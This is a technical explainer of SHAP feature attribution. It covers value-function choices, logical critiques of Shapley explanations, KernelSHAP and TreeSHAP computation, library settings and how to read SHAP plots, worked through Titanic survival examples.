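Investigators sometimes want the leaked credit. Mase and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which a lender avoids certain neighbourhoods and so disadvantages a group without recording who belongs to it. Marginal values for the missing attribute are always zero, but cohort Shapley can reveal its indirect influence. Mase and colleagues warn that a large value does not by itself prove redlining.

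The conditional function is hard to estimate in practice because each coalition needs its own average over matching cases, and there may be few or none. Aas and her co-authors weight real cases by their distance from the case in question, while others fit a statistical model of how the features vary together. The choice of method can change the answer. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* lists the software packages shapr, which offers many conditional estimators, and xplainfi, which offers both functions for overall importance scores. Neither package provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional importances.

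For the Titanic classifier, the marginal function is better for learning how the model uses its columns, as long as the background rows do not produce too many implausible passengers. The conditional function is better for learning what can be inferred about a passenger from a third-class ticket.

### Features that cannot change the prediction

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang raise an objection that applies to both functions. In their examples every combination of inputs is equally likely, so the features are independent and the marginal and conditional values are the same. They made the objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and, for a wider audience, in *Explainability is Not a Game* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024).

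The standard of comparison comes from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set. Otherwise it is irrelevant, meaning it is never needed to guarantee the prediction.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The model has two yes-or-no features:

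| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the top row. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. The values of the coalitions are v(neither) = 0.75, v(feature 1) = 1, v(feature 2) = 1.25 and v(both) = 1. Feature 1 contributes +0.25 when added first and −0.25 when added second, so its SHAP value is 0. Feature 2 contributes +0.5 when added first and 0 when added second, so its SHAP value is +0.25, which gives the irrelevant feature all the credit.

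An output of 1.5 is not a probability, but multiplying every output by 0.2 and adding 0.3 fixes this, giving 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The SHAP values become 0 and +0.05, and the problem with them remains.

The same effect occurs in larger trees. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a decision tree with two relevant and two irrelevant features. The relevant features have SHAP values of 0 and the irrelevant ones have values of −0.042 and −0.208, so the irrelevant features rank first and second by absolute value.

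*Explainability is Not a Game* illustrates why this happens with two decision trees that predict how many extracurricular activities a student at an invented college will take up. Both trees predict one activity for every honours student, whatever the student's home or subject. They differ only for arts students outside the honours programme, for whom the first tree predicts 4 or 7 activities and the second predicts 2 or 3. That difference alone changes the SHAP value of being in the honours programme for an honours student of science, from 0 in the first tree to +0.278, the largest of the three features' values, in the second.

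Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such problems are among all functions with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, excluding the two constant ones. More than 99% had an irrelevant feature with a nonzero SHAP value. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest value. None had the most extreme problem, seen in the two-feature example, where every relevant feature has a value of zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. These percentages count functions, each of which has 16 possible inputs, so the percentage of individual predictions affected may be lower.

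### The proposed repair

Marques-Silva and colleagues do not blame the Shapley value itself. They blame the value function, and propose another:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the two-feature example, v is 1 for every coalition that contains feature 1 and is 0 for the others, so feature 1 gets a value of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In general, a feature gets zero under this function exactly when it is irrelevant. Models with numerical outputs need a tolerance, which is the amount an output may change and still count as the same prediction.

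The repair has a drawback, which the example of a man in first class shows. If the classifier predicts "survived" whenever the probability is at least 0.5, it predicts that he died, as it does for men in every class, so his sex alone guarantees the prediction. The new function gives sex a value of 1 and class a value of 0. The marginal function gives sex −0.199 and class +0.184, because a first-class ticket raised his probability of survival considerably, though never enough to change the prediction. The new function is the right one for explaining the prediction, but for explaining the probability it discards most of the information, including whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

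Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, their program for the new values, with the SHAP software on 11 data sets. They scored the similarity of the two programs' rankings of the top five features from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data and about 0.7 for another small tree, but close to 0 for some larger models and 0 for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two, which is too strong for the small trees. Low scores are also to be expected when two programs compute different quantities, so they do not show which ranking is better.

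*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025), the conference paper on the repair, also proposes changes to the existing SHAP software that remove some of the known problems with almost no loss of speed.

Huang and Marques-Silva answered several objections in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). One was that SHAP values have other definitions, and they replied that fixed baselines did even worse in their first experiments. Another was that their classifiers are tiny, and they replied that computing exact values for complex classifiers is unrealistic. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists misleading importance among the limitations of Shapley-based explanations. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that does not dispute the examples but cites the method's record of discoveries and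 the more than 34,000 citations of the 2017 paper. They respond that popularity cannot establish rigor.

A better defence is that SHAP values and logical relevance measure different things. In the two-feature example, someone who knows nothing else and learns that feature 2 is 1 should raise the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. The SHAP value is the average effect of learning feature 2, including when feature 1 is not yet known. Logical relevance depends only on which features guarantee the final prediction. This defence justifies the numbers, but the example still shows that the common reading of the longest bar in a SHAP chart as the feature that determined the prediction can be wrong.

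### What a value of zero means

Feature 1 scores zero because a +0.25 and a −0.25 cancel out. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) ask more generally what a zero score lets us conclude about a feature, and the answer depends on the value function.

Their result for the marginal case concerns a function they write with the do-operator, the notation for interventions in causal inference. This is the marginal function if the interventions act only on the model's inputs. The dummy axiom guarantees a value of zero for a feature that does nothing, but a feature with a value of zero may still matter, because positive contributions in some coalitions can cancel negative ones in others. They know of no condition that rules this out in general, and no evidence that it is common in practice. The contributions of Johnny D's fare, which pushed his prediction both ways, nearly cancelled.

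Fixed-baseline values have the same one-way guarantee, but they can also be zero because the case and the reference have the same value for the feature, as with the two third-class passengers above. Such a zero doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

Even the one-way guarantee fails for the conditional function, as the copied fare's value of −0.0875 shows. A conditional value of zero does not prove that a feature is unrelated to the output either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions* (2025) gives a counterexample with a linear model that uses only one feature, which takes the values 1, −1, 2 and −2 equally often. A second feature is the square of the first. If the square is 4, the first feature is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so the expected output stays the same. The second feature gets zero in every case, yet it is not independent of the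 output, since it determines how far the output lies from its average.

Raskutti and colleagues also consider a risk-based function, in which v(S) measures how well a model predicts the real outcome from the features in S. Here a feature counts as unimportant if leaving it out makes the full model no worse, but it can still score above zero. In their example, one feature influences a second, which influences a third, which influences the outcome. The first feature adds nothing once the third is known, but it helps in coalitions that lack the other two, and its score averages over those coalitions as well. The copied fare would score above zero for the same reason, although any model that has class doesn't need it.

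One remedy, MinShap, takes a feature's smallest contribution over all coalitions instead of the average. It gives the first feature in the chain zero, as intended. But it would also give zero to both class and its copy, because each adds nothing once the other is known. In simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, MinShap gave zero to every feature when each important one had a close substitute in the data, and when features mattered only in combination.

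## How does software compute the values?

A model with d features has 2^d coalitions, so a model with 30 features has more than a billion. Under the marginal function, every coalition also needs one run of the model for each background row. Explaining one passenger with seven features and 891 background passengers takes 128 × 891, or about 114,000 runs, which a laptop can manage. With 20 features it would take more than 900 million. Software avoids this many runs either by sampling coalitions, which works for any model, or by using the structure of one kind of model, most often decision trees.

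### Sampling orders

The simplest approach is to use a random sample of the feature orders instead of all of them. Each order gives a marginal contribution for every feature and needs only d + 1 values of v. The average of a feature's marginal contributions over many random orders approaches its Shapley value.

The Python library shap, which most tutorials use, has a PermutationExplainer that runs through each order of the features forwards and then backwards. According to SHAP's documentation, one forward and backward run gives exact values for any model in which features interact no more than two at a time. This works because any two features swap order in the backward run. For the third-class woman, the joint amount of −0.081 therefore goes to class in one order and to sex in the other, and each feature ends up with half.

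One pair of passes is not enough when an amount depends on three features together. The forward pass gives the whole amount to the last of the three and the backward pass gives it to the first, so the middle one gets nothing, although each should get a third. More random orders reduce this error. The library's older calling method uses 10 orders by default, and each order requires 2 × (d + 1) averages over the background data. For seven features that makes 160 averages, more than the 128 that the exact calculation needs, so sampling saves no computation on a small Titanic model.

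The estimates always add up to the prediction minus the base value, even if the individual ones are still far off, because the contributions in every order add up to that difference.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper introduced a different sampling method, KernelSHAP, which treats the problem as a regression. The software draws a set of coalitions and computes v(S) for each one. It then looks for one number per feature, such that the base value plus the numbers of the known features comes as close as possible to v(S) across all the coalitions drawn. The fit minimises squared errors, and each coalition has the weight

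(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where s is the number of known features and C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With seven features, the weight is 0.143 for a coalition with one or six known features, 0.029 for two or five, and 0.014 for three or four. Very small and very large coalitions count most because they show what a feature does almost alone, or when almost everything else is known.

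The formula divides by zero for the empty coalition and the full one, so their weights are infinite. Lundberg and Lee replace these weights with two constraints: the starting number must equal the base value, and the total must equal the prediction.

For the woman, only two coalitions remain in this regression, with equal weights. Sex alone moves the expected output by +0.317 and class alone by −0.120, a total of +0.197, but the constraint requires a total of +0.116. Least squares subtracts half of the 0.081 excess from each, leaving +0.276 and −0.160, the same values as averaging over the two orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression over all coalitions always gives the Shapley values. LIME solves a similar regression with weights chosen by rule of thumb, so its values are generally different.

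KernelSHAP can have two sources of sampling error. If there are too many coalitions to list, the regression uses a random sample of them, and a different sample gives slightly different values. The value v(S) is also an average over background rows, so a small sample of rows adds an error that using more coalitions cannot remove.

Most Titanic models have few enough features for the software to evaluate every coalition, which avoids sampling error. According to SHAP's documentation, the Python library's KernelExplainer evaluates up to 2d + 2,048 coalitions by default for a model with d features, which is enough to cover every coalition of 11 features. The R package kernelshap evaluates every coalition for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more. For larger models, the Python library's sampling is semi-deterministic, according to shapr's change log. It includes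 the coalitions with the largest weights first and samples only from the rest.

Since version 0.47.0, KernelExplainer by default selects ten features for the regression and gives the others a value of zero. This matters for models with more than ten columns, which a Titanic model can easily have if its author gives each port and each ticket class its own column.

Researchers are still improving the sampling methods. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduce ProxySHAP, which trains a boosted-tree model to predict v(S) from the list of known features. It computes the tree model's values exactly and uses the same samples to estimate how far they are from the classifier's values. On 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier estimators of interaction values. The correction step reliably improves the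 values of single features, but for interactions they recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 features.

### How TreeSHAP walks down a tree

For tree models, the TreeSHAP algorithm accounts for every coalition without listing them all, so sampling is unnecessary (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*).

A decision tree can reproduce the two-feature classifier by splitting on sex first and then on class, which gives six leaves, one for each combination. To find v for a coalition, the software starts at the top of the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the woman's value. At a split on an unknown feature, it goes down every branch and weights each one by the share of training rows that took it. The tree already stores these row counts, so the calculation needs no background data.

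For v(female), the walk takes the female branch and then divides over the classes. Of the 314 women, 94 were in first class, 76 in second and 144 in third, so:

v(female) = 0.299 × 0.968 + 0.242 × 0.921 + 0.459 × 0.500 = 0.742

For v(third class), the walk divides at the top, where 35.2% of the rows are women and 64.8% are men, and then takes the third-class branch on each side:

v(third class) = 0.352 × 0.500 + 0.648 × 0.135 = 0.264

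Repeating the walk for every coalition takes time proportional to T × L × 2^d for T trees with up to L leaves each and d features. TreeSHAP avoids the 2^d by working through the leaves instead of the coalitions. A coalition's weight at a leaf is a product with one factor for each feature on the path to that leaf. For an unknown feature, the factor is the share of rows that its split sends towards the leaf. For a known feature, it is 1 if the passenger's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. Features that are not on the path have no effect on that leaf.

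This is how the six leaves produce the woman's SHAP value for sex:

| Leaf | Output | Sex factor, unknown → known | Class factor, unknown → known | Amount for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, first class | 0.968 | 0.352 → 1 | 0.299 → 0 | +0.094 |
| Woman, second class | 0.921 | 0.352 → 1 | 0.242 → 0 | +0.072 |
| Woman, third class | 0.500 | 0.352 → 1 | 0.459 → 1 | +0.236 |
| Man, first class | 0.369 | 0.648 → 0 | 0.211 → 0 | −0.025 |
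| Man, second class | 0.157 | 0.648 → 0 | 0.187 → 0 | −0.010 |
| Man, third class | 0.135 | 0.648 → 0 | 0.601 → 1 | −0.070 |
| Total | | | | +0.297 |

Each amount is the product of the leaf's output, the change in the sex factor, and the average of the two class factors. The class factors are averaged because class is unknown in one order and known in the other.

On a longer path, the average runs over all coalitions of the other features, but the Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size. The algorithm therefore keeps one running total for each size and updates these totals whenever the path reaches a new feature. If a feature appears twice on a path, the algorithm removes its old factor before adding the new one. At the leaf, it removes each feature in turn to get the total for the other features. A path of depth D contains at most D features, so the work per leaf grows with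 D², and the running time for the whole model is proportional to T × L × D².

Lundberg and colleagues needed 0.08 seconds to explain an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. Checking every coalition would take impractically long on such a model. Either method is fast for the four-feature model used for Braund's prediction, which has only 16 coalitions.

### Two trees, one function, two explanations

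A second tree can compute the same function by splitting on class first and then on sex. It gives every passenger the same output as the first tree, but the woman's SHAP values change:

| Method | v(female) | v(third class) | Sex | Ticket class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, tree splits on sex first | 0.742 | 0.264 | +0.297 | −0.181 |
| TreeSHAP, tree splits on class first | 0.700 | 0.242 | +0.287 | −0.171 |
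| Marginal function | 0.700 | 0.264 | +0.276 | −0.160 |
| Conditional function | 0.742 | 0.242 | +0.308 | −0.192 |

This happens because a branch's row shares reflect the splits above it but not those below. When the tree splits on sex first, the class shares under the female branch are those of women, so v(female) equals the conditional average. But the shares of women and men at the top stay at 35.2% and 64.8% even if the coalition contains class, so v(third class) equals the marginal average. In the other tree, v(third class) equals the conditional average and v(female) the marginal average. The software therefore mixes the two value functions in a way that depends on how training arranged the splits.

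This version is called path-dependent TreeSHAP. The 2018 paper presents it as a way to estimate the conditional expectation, but in each of these trees only one of the two coalition values is the conditional expectation. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, more cautiously call it "a convenient approximation of the conditional distribution". Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge that it can give different explanations for equivalent trees, and say it is the most widely used version because it is fast.

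TreeSHAP's values differ between the two trees by about 0.010 for each feature, much less than with the Saabas method, which TreeSHAP replaced. The Saabas method follows only the passenger's own path and credits the change in average output at each split to the feature used there, which amounts to using a single order of the features. It gives the woman's sex +0.358 in the first tree and +0.258 in the second, a difference of 0.100.

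Lundberg and colleagues criticised the Saabas method because it can lower a feature's value when the model relies on that feature more. In their example, one tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A second tree adds 10 for cough, so the risk is 90 with both symptoms and 10 with cough alone. For a patient with both symptoms, and with equally many people in every leaf, the Saabas value of cough falls from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. The shap library still offers the Saabas method through an option named "approximate", but its documentation warns that the method puts too much weight on lower splits.

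### Filling in from background data

TreeSHAP also has a background mode, which computes the marginal function. For each background passenger, it combines that passenger's values with those of the passenger being explained and sends the combination down the tree. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes each leaf by the features that must be known and those that must be unknown for the combination to reach it. If a leaf needs *a* features to be known and *b* to be unknown, each known feature receives output / [*a* × C(*a* + *b*, *a*)] and each unknown feature receives −output / [*b* × C(*a* + *b*, *a*)], where output is the leaf's output.

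For the third-class woman and a background passenger who is a man in first class, the combination can reach four leaves:

| Leaf | Must be known | Must be unknown | Output | Amount for sex | Amount for class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, third class | Sex and class | | 0.500 | +0.250 | +0.250 |
| Woman, first class | Sex | Class | 0.968 | +0.484 | −0.484 |
| Man, third class | Class | Sex | 0.135 | −0.068 | +0.068 |
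| Man, first class | | Sex and class | 0.369 | −0.184 | −0.184 |
| Total | | | | +0.482 | −0.351 |

These totals, rounded after adding, match the fixed-baseline values for the same reference passenger, so averaging over all 891 background passengers gives the marginal values. The calculation does not use the row counts in the tree, and both trees produce the same values.

The drawback is speed. In the original algorithm, the time grows with the number of explained rows multiplied by the number of background rows.

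### Faster algorithms from 2025 and 2026

Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, mainly speeds up the background mode. Background rows with the same results at every split on the way to a leaf have the same effect there, so Woodelf counts the rows that share each pattern of results and processes each pattern once. Its running time therefore grows with the sum of explained and background rows instead of their product. PLTreeShap, an algorithm from 2023, already had this property, but Woodelf uses large array operations that run quickly on ordinary processors and graphics chips (GPUs).

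The two researchers tested Woodelf on a network-intrusion data set, explaining about 3 million rows against a background of 5 million for an XGBoost model with 100 trees. Woodelf took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. PLTreeShap took 44 minutes, and they estimated that the shap package would take eight years. Woodelf did less well in the path-dependent mode, taking 3.3 seconds on a GPU for a fraud data set, while an older GPU program took 0.9. The running time of one of Woodelf's steps doesn't depend on the size of the data set but grows exponentially with tree depth, so the researchers expect older programs to be faster on small tables or very deep trees. A Titanic analysis, with 891 rows, has little to gain from Woodelf.

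Quadrature-TreeSHAP speeds up the path-dependent mode by replacing the sum over coalitions with an integral. For the third-class woman under the marginal function, suppose that her class is known with probability p. The average contribution of her sex is then

(1 − p) × 0.317 + p × 0.236,

and the average of this expression over all p from 0 to 1 is her SHAP value, +0.276. With more features the expression becomes a polynomial of higher degree. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, finds the exact integral of a polynomial from its values at a few points. For two features one point is enough, p = 0.5.

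Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points reach the limit of the computer's precision even for very deep trees, so depth hardly affects the computation per branch. On 12 XGBoost models, their program was 1.06 to 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on a CPU, with a median of 3.84, and 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than the existing GPU program. For pairwise interaction values, it was 3.80 to 58.11 times faster on a CPU but slower in 3 of 11 comparisons on a GPU. The developers have merged the CPU version into XGBoost for the release after 3.2.0. The shap library passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost, so its users get the faster code without changing anything. The Python package shapiq also uses Quadrature-TreeSHAP for its path-dependent mode and can call Woodelf for large data sets.

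Accuracy was a second reason for the change. Rounding errors in the original TreeSHAP become serious in trees deeper than 32 levels, and some faster variants are even less accurate. Li and colleagues found that errors in one of them, Linear TreeShap, were up to 10^15 times larger than those in their own stable algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap, which also uses quadrature. Titanic models are rarely deep enough for this to matter, since XGBoost limits trees to a depth of six by default.

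*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same integral to any model whose coalition values are products of one factor per feature, or weighted sums of such products. These include trees, logistic regression if its output is in odds, and some models for time-to-event data. Evaluating the integral at half as many points as there are features, rounded up, gives exact values. Users can also set a maximum error, and the program works out in advance how many points it needs. For a time-to-event model with 396,065 features, an exact explanation took about five minutes on a GPU, and one with a maximum error of one millionth took 0.36 seconds. This guarantee covers only the integration, not rounding errors or the error from using a sample of background rows.

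### Settings that change the numbers

These algorithms reduce the time or the rounding error of a calculation, but the user's settings determine which calculation the software performs. In shap's TreeExplainer, the most important choice is whether to supply background data. According to SHAP's documentation, the default since version 0.47 is "auto", which uses the marginal function if there is background data and the path-dependent method if there is none. The marginal function is therefore the default only for users who supply background data, although the paper on semiparametric inference for conditional Shapley values implies that it is the default for everyone. Basu (2025), in *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, a conference tutorial, passes only the model to TreeExplainer and so gets path-dependent values. For the woman, the same call would give +0.297 or +0.287 for sex, depending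 on the tree, and adding the 891 passengers as background data would give +0.276.

The library can check that the SHAP values add up to the model's output, but passing this check doesn't show which method produced them. For example, all four rows in the earlier comparison of methods add up to 0.116.

**Background sample.** A user who supplies all 891 passengers may not get an average over all of them. According to the library's documentation, its standard background object, Independent, has a default maximum of 100 rows and subsamples anything larger. Nadel and Wettenstein report that it uses the first 100 rows. Version 0.52.0 (May 2026) logs a message when it subsamples, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). A random sample of 100 passengers would typically put the two-feature classifier's base value about 0.03 away from 0.384, and the woman's value for sex about 0.02 away from +0.276.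 That is as large as the gap between path-dependent and marginal values in the sex-first tree. Raising the maximum takes little extra computation on a table of this size.

**Output scale.** By default, TreeExplainer explains a model's "raw" output. This is log-odds for an XGBoost classifier, but probabilities for a random forest from the Python library scikit-learn, with one set of SHAP values for "died" and another for "survived". The default SHAP values for the two models are therefore in different units. TreeExplainer can explain an XGBoost model's probabilities, but only in the background mode.

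Even log-odds values come in two versions. By default, TreeExplainer averages XGBoost's log-odds over the background rows. KernelExplainer with the "logit" setting averages probabilities first and then converts the average to log-odds, an approach that SHAP's documentation recommends for some purposes. The woman's values under the marginal function are:

| Calculation | Base value | Sex | Ticket class |
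|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.384 | +0.276 | −0.160 |
| Log-odds, averaged as log-odds | −0.429 | +1.48 | −1.05 |
| Log-odds, converted after averaging probabilities | −0.473 | +1.17 | −0.70 |

Sex is 1.4 times as important as class in the second row and 1.7 times as important in the third, although both rows are in log-odds.

**Separate columns for categories.** Many programs cannot use a category such as "third class" directly, so analysts often replace it with one yes-or-no column per category (one-hot encoding). SHAP then gives each column its own value. Suppose a tree splits first on whether the passenger is in third class and then, if not, on whether the passenger is in first class. For the third-class woman, the marginal function gives −0.151 to "third class: yes", −0.013 to "first class: no" and 0 to the second-class column, which the tree doesn't use. These add up to −0.164,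 compared with −0.160 for a single class column, and her value for sex rises from +0.276 to +0.280.

The totals differ because the software now fills in each column separately. It can combine the woman's "first class: no" with a first-class passenger's "third class: no", which the tree treats as second class. Adding up the columns' SHAP values afterwards is still a good approximation in this example, and Seldon's Alibi library has an option that does it automatically. Basu instead avoids the extra columns by giving XGBoost the categories directly, so each categorical feature keeps a single SHAP value.

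The library version can also affect the SHAP values of the 177 passengers without a recorded age, if the analyst leaves the blanks for the model to handle. According to the release notes, version 0.47.1 fixed wrong SHAP values for missing data in tree models from newer scikit-learn versions. Version 0.52.0 corrected the GPU code so that it sends missing values down the same branch as the XGBoost model does.

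## How are SHAP plots and averages read?

The Python library shap can draw SHAP values as charts. A waterfall plot shows the values for one passenger, beeswarm and dependence plots show them for many passengers, and a bar plot usually shows averages.

### The waterfall plot

A waterfall plot shows the same sum as Braund's table. Its horizontal axis is the model's output, here in log-odds. The *waterfall plot* page of SHAP's documentation explains that the plot is read from the bottom up. It starts at the base value, and each row moves the output by one feature's SHAP value, to the right in red or to the left in blue, ending at the prediction at the top. Grey text gives the passenger's value for each feature.

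The function puts the largest SHAP values at the top, according to its SHAP reference page. Braund's chart therefore starts at −0.586 and moves to −0.781 with his age, −0.444 with his relative aboard, −0.902 with his ticket class and −1.856 with his sex. This order depends only on the size of the values, not on how the trees use the features. The chart shows that being male lowered Braund's predicted log-odds of survival by 0.954 compared with the model's average output, more than any other feature moved them.

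The plot has ten rows by default. If a model has more features, the last row shows the sum of the SHAP values closest to zero, so positive and negative values can cancel out there.

A waterfall plot also can't show how the prediction would change if a feature had a different value. The SHAP documentation gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One person's capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the prediction, which looks like a mistake. A chart of many people shows that, in this model, small capital gains lower the prediction more than no gain does. The documentation doesn't explain why, but recommends looking more closely at the data and retraining on resampled rows to measure the uncertainty.

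### Log-odds and the base value

It is tempting to read −0.954 as "95 percentage points", or at least as a fixed reduction in the chance of survival. It is a fixed reduction only in log-odds. In percentage points, its size depends on the starting probability:

| Probability before | Probability after −0.954 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88.0% | −7.0 |
| 50% | 27.8% | −22.2 |
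| 35.8% (the base value) | 17.7% | −18.1 |
| 5% | 2.0% | −3.0 |

Even for Braund, the change in probability depends on where sex comes in the chart. As the top row, sex lowers his probability of survival from 28.9% to 13.5%, or about 15 points. As the bottom row, it would lower the probability from 35.8% to 17.7%, or 18 points. Readers who need percentage points can have the software explain the probability itself, which gives a different set of SHAP values.

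The base value can similarly be mistaken for the survival rate. Braund's chart starts at 36%, although 38% of passengers survived, partly because the base value averages log-odds instead of probabilities. This averaging can also raise the figure. The two-feature classifier's average log-odds, −0.429, convert to 39.4%, while its average probability is 38.4%. The base value of an XGBoost model can also differ because TreeExplainer had no background data, as in the tutorial that produced Braund's values. TreeExplainer then computes the base value from counts stored in the trees, which XGBoost weights towards passengers whose predictions were close to 50% during training.

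Positive SHAP values therefore don't mean that a passenger probably survived. If Braund's four values had added up to +0.18, his chart would have ended to the right of its starting point, at a 40% probability of survival, and the classifier would still have predicted that he died.

### Beeswarm and dependence plots

A beeswarm plot has one row per feature and one dot per passenger in each row. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* explains that a dot's horizontal position is its SHAP value, and that dots pile up where many passengers have similar SHAP values. Colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high, so its meaning depends on how the table codes the feature. In *Examining interactions between features with SHAP interactions*, the tutorial with Braund's prediction, men are coded 1 and women 0, so red dots are men. In the ticket class row, red means third class, the cheapest.

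In that tutorial's plot, the values for sex reach about +4 for women and −2 for men. This means that in the model, being female raised some women's log-odds of survival by about 4, while being male lowered no man's by much more than 2. The dots for age run from children on the positive side to older passengers on the negative side, with many middle-aged passengers near zero. The plot doesn't show which dots in different rows belong to the same passenger, so readers can't tell from it whether the women at +4 were in first class.

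A dependence plot, which the library calls a scatter plot, shows one feature in more detail. According to SHAP's *scatter plot*, each dot is one row of the data, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. A grey histogram along the bottom shows how common each value is. Passengers with no recorded age appear as grey ticks on the vertical axis only if the analyst left the ages blank, according to SHAP's reference page. In the tutorial's data, these passengers are in the column of dots at age 28.

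The two-feature classifier is small enough to list everything a plot of it would contain. These are its SHAP values in probability, under the marginal function:

| Passenger | Number | Sex | Ticket class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, first class | 94 | +0.352 | +0.232 |
| Woman, second class | 76 | +0.406 | +0.132 |
| Woman, third class | 144 | +0.276 | −0.160 |
| Man, first class | 122 | −0.199 | +0.184 |
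| Man, second class | 108 | −0.228 | +0.002 |
| Man, third class | 347 | −0.158 | −0.091 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | | 0.233 | 0.122 |

In a dependence plot for sex, the women's dots would lie at three heights, +0.276, +0.352 and +0.406. Without interactions they would all lie at the same height, so the spread is a sign that sex interacts with another feature. Colouring the dots by ticket class would show that the other feature is class, and that the classifier's SHAP value for being female is higher in second class than in third. Under the conditional function, correlated features can also spread the dots, even for a model that just adds up its features.

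### Bar plots and mean absolute SHAP

The usual bar plot shows each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, the average of its SHAP values with the signs removed. For the two-feature classifier, the bars would be 0.233 for sex and 0.122 for class. This means that, averaged over the 891 passengers, sex moved the predicted probability by 23 percentage points and class by 12, in either direction.

The bar plot averages the SHAP values without their signs because the positive and negative values cancel out, making the ordinary average exactly zero for both features. The bars therefore show how large the values are but not their direction, so a classifier that favoured men by the same amounts would have the same bar plot.

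The bar of 0.233 also combines men and women. The average SHAP value for sex is +0.330 among women and −0.180 among men, and 0.233 is closer in size to the men's figure because there were more men. SHAP's *bar plot* shows how to draw separate bars for groups such as men and women, which would reveal this difference. The same function can also plot the signed SHAP values for a single row. The two kinds of chart look alike, so the reader has to check which one it is.

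Averages also hide features that strongly affect the predictions for only a few people. A column that moved the log-odds of five passengers by 3 and had no effect on the rest would have a mean absolute SHAP value of only 0.017. In SHAP's income example, age has the largest average, but capital gain has the largest single value. The library can sort features by maximum or 95th percentile instead of average.

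### Interaction values

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool for charting interactions, motivated by a limitation of ordinary SHAP plots. Its example is a 30-year-old woman on the *Titanic*. The calculation behind her SHAP plot accounts for interactions, but the plot doesn't show how her class, sex and age worked together.

SHAP interaction values make part of this visible. Lundberg and colleagues defined them in their 2018 paper on TreeSHAP. For two features i and j, and a coalition S that contains neither, the joint amount is

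∇(S) = v(S, i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S)

This is how much the contribution of i changes when j is already known. It is zero for every S if the model adds up the two features separately. The interaction value is a weighted sum over all such coalitions:

Φ(i, j) = Σ [s! (n − s − 2)! / (2 (n − 1)!)] × ∇(S)

Here n is the number of features and s is the number in S. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between Φ(i, j) and Φ(j, i). A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus the sum of its interaction values. For the third-class woman, this gives the same split as the earlier hand calculation, with main effects of +0.317 and −0.120 and half of the −0.081 interaction for each feature.

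Lundberg and colleagues tested whether splitting an interaction equally between features matches people's intuition. They showed 34 online participants the tree in which only patients with both fever and cough have a high disease risk, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase in risk between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. This only weakly supports splitting interactions equally in general, because the two symptoms play the same role in that tree.

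With four features, each passenger has a four-by-four matrix. Braund's is below, in log-odds, with the main effects on the diagonal:

| | Sex | Ticket class | Age | Siblings or spouses | Total (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | **−1.149** | +0.219 | −0.102 | +0.078 | −0.954 |
| Ticket class | +0.219 | **−0.829** | +0.121 | +0.030 | −0.458 |
| Age | −0.102 | +0.121 | **−0.456** | +0.242 | −0.195 |
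| Siblings or spouses | +0.078 | +0.030 | +0.242 | **−0.013** | +0.337 |

Being male has a main effect of −1.149. Its interactions with class and with having a relative aboard offset part of this, while its interaction with age makes it more negative, for a total of −0.954. The positive interaction with class fits the passenger data, in which men's and women's survival rates were closer in third class than in first or second.

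In Braund's waterfall plot, his relative aboard has a SHAP value of +0.337, but the bottom row shows that its main effect is −0.013. The benefit comes from interactions with other features, mainly his age. The base value and the four main effects alone would give him a survival probability of 4.6%, and the interactions raise it to 13.5%.

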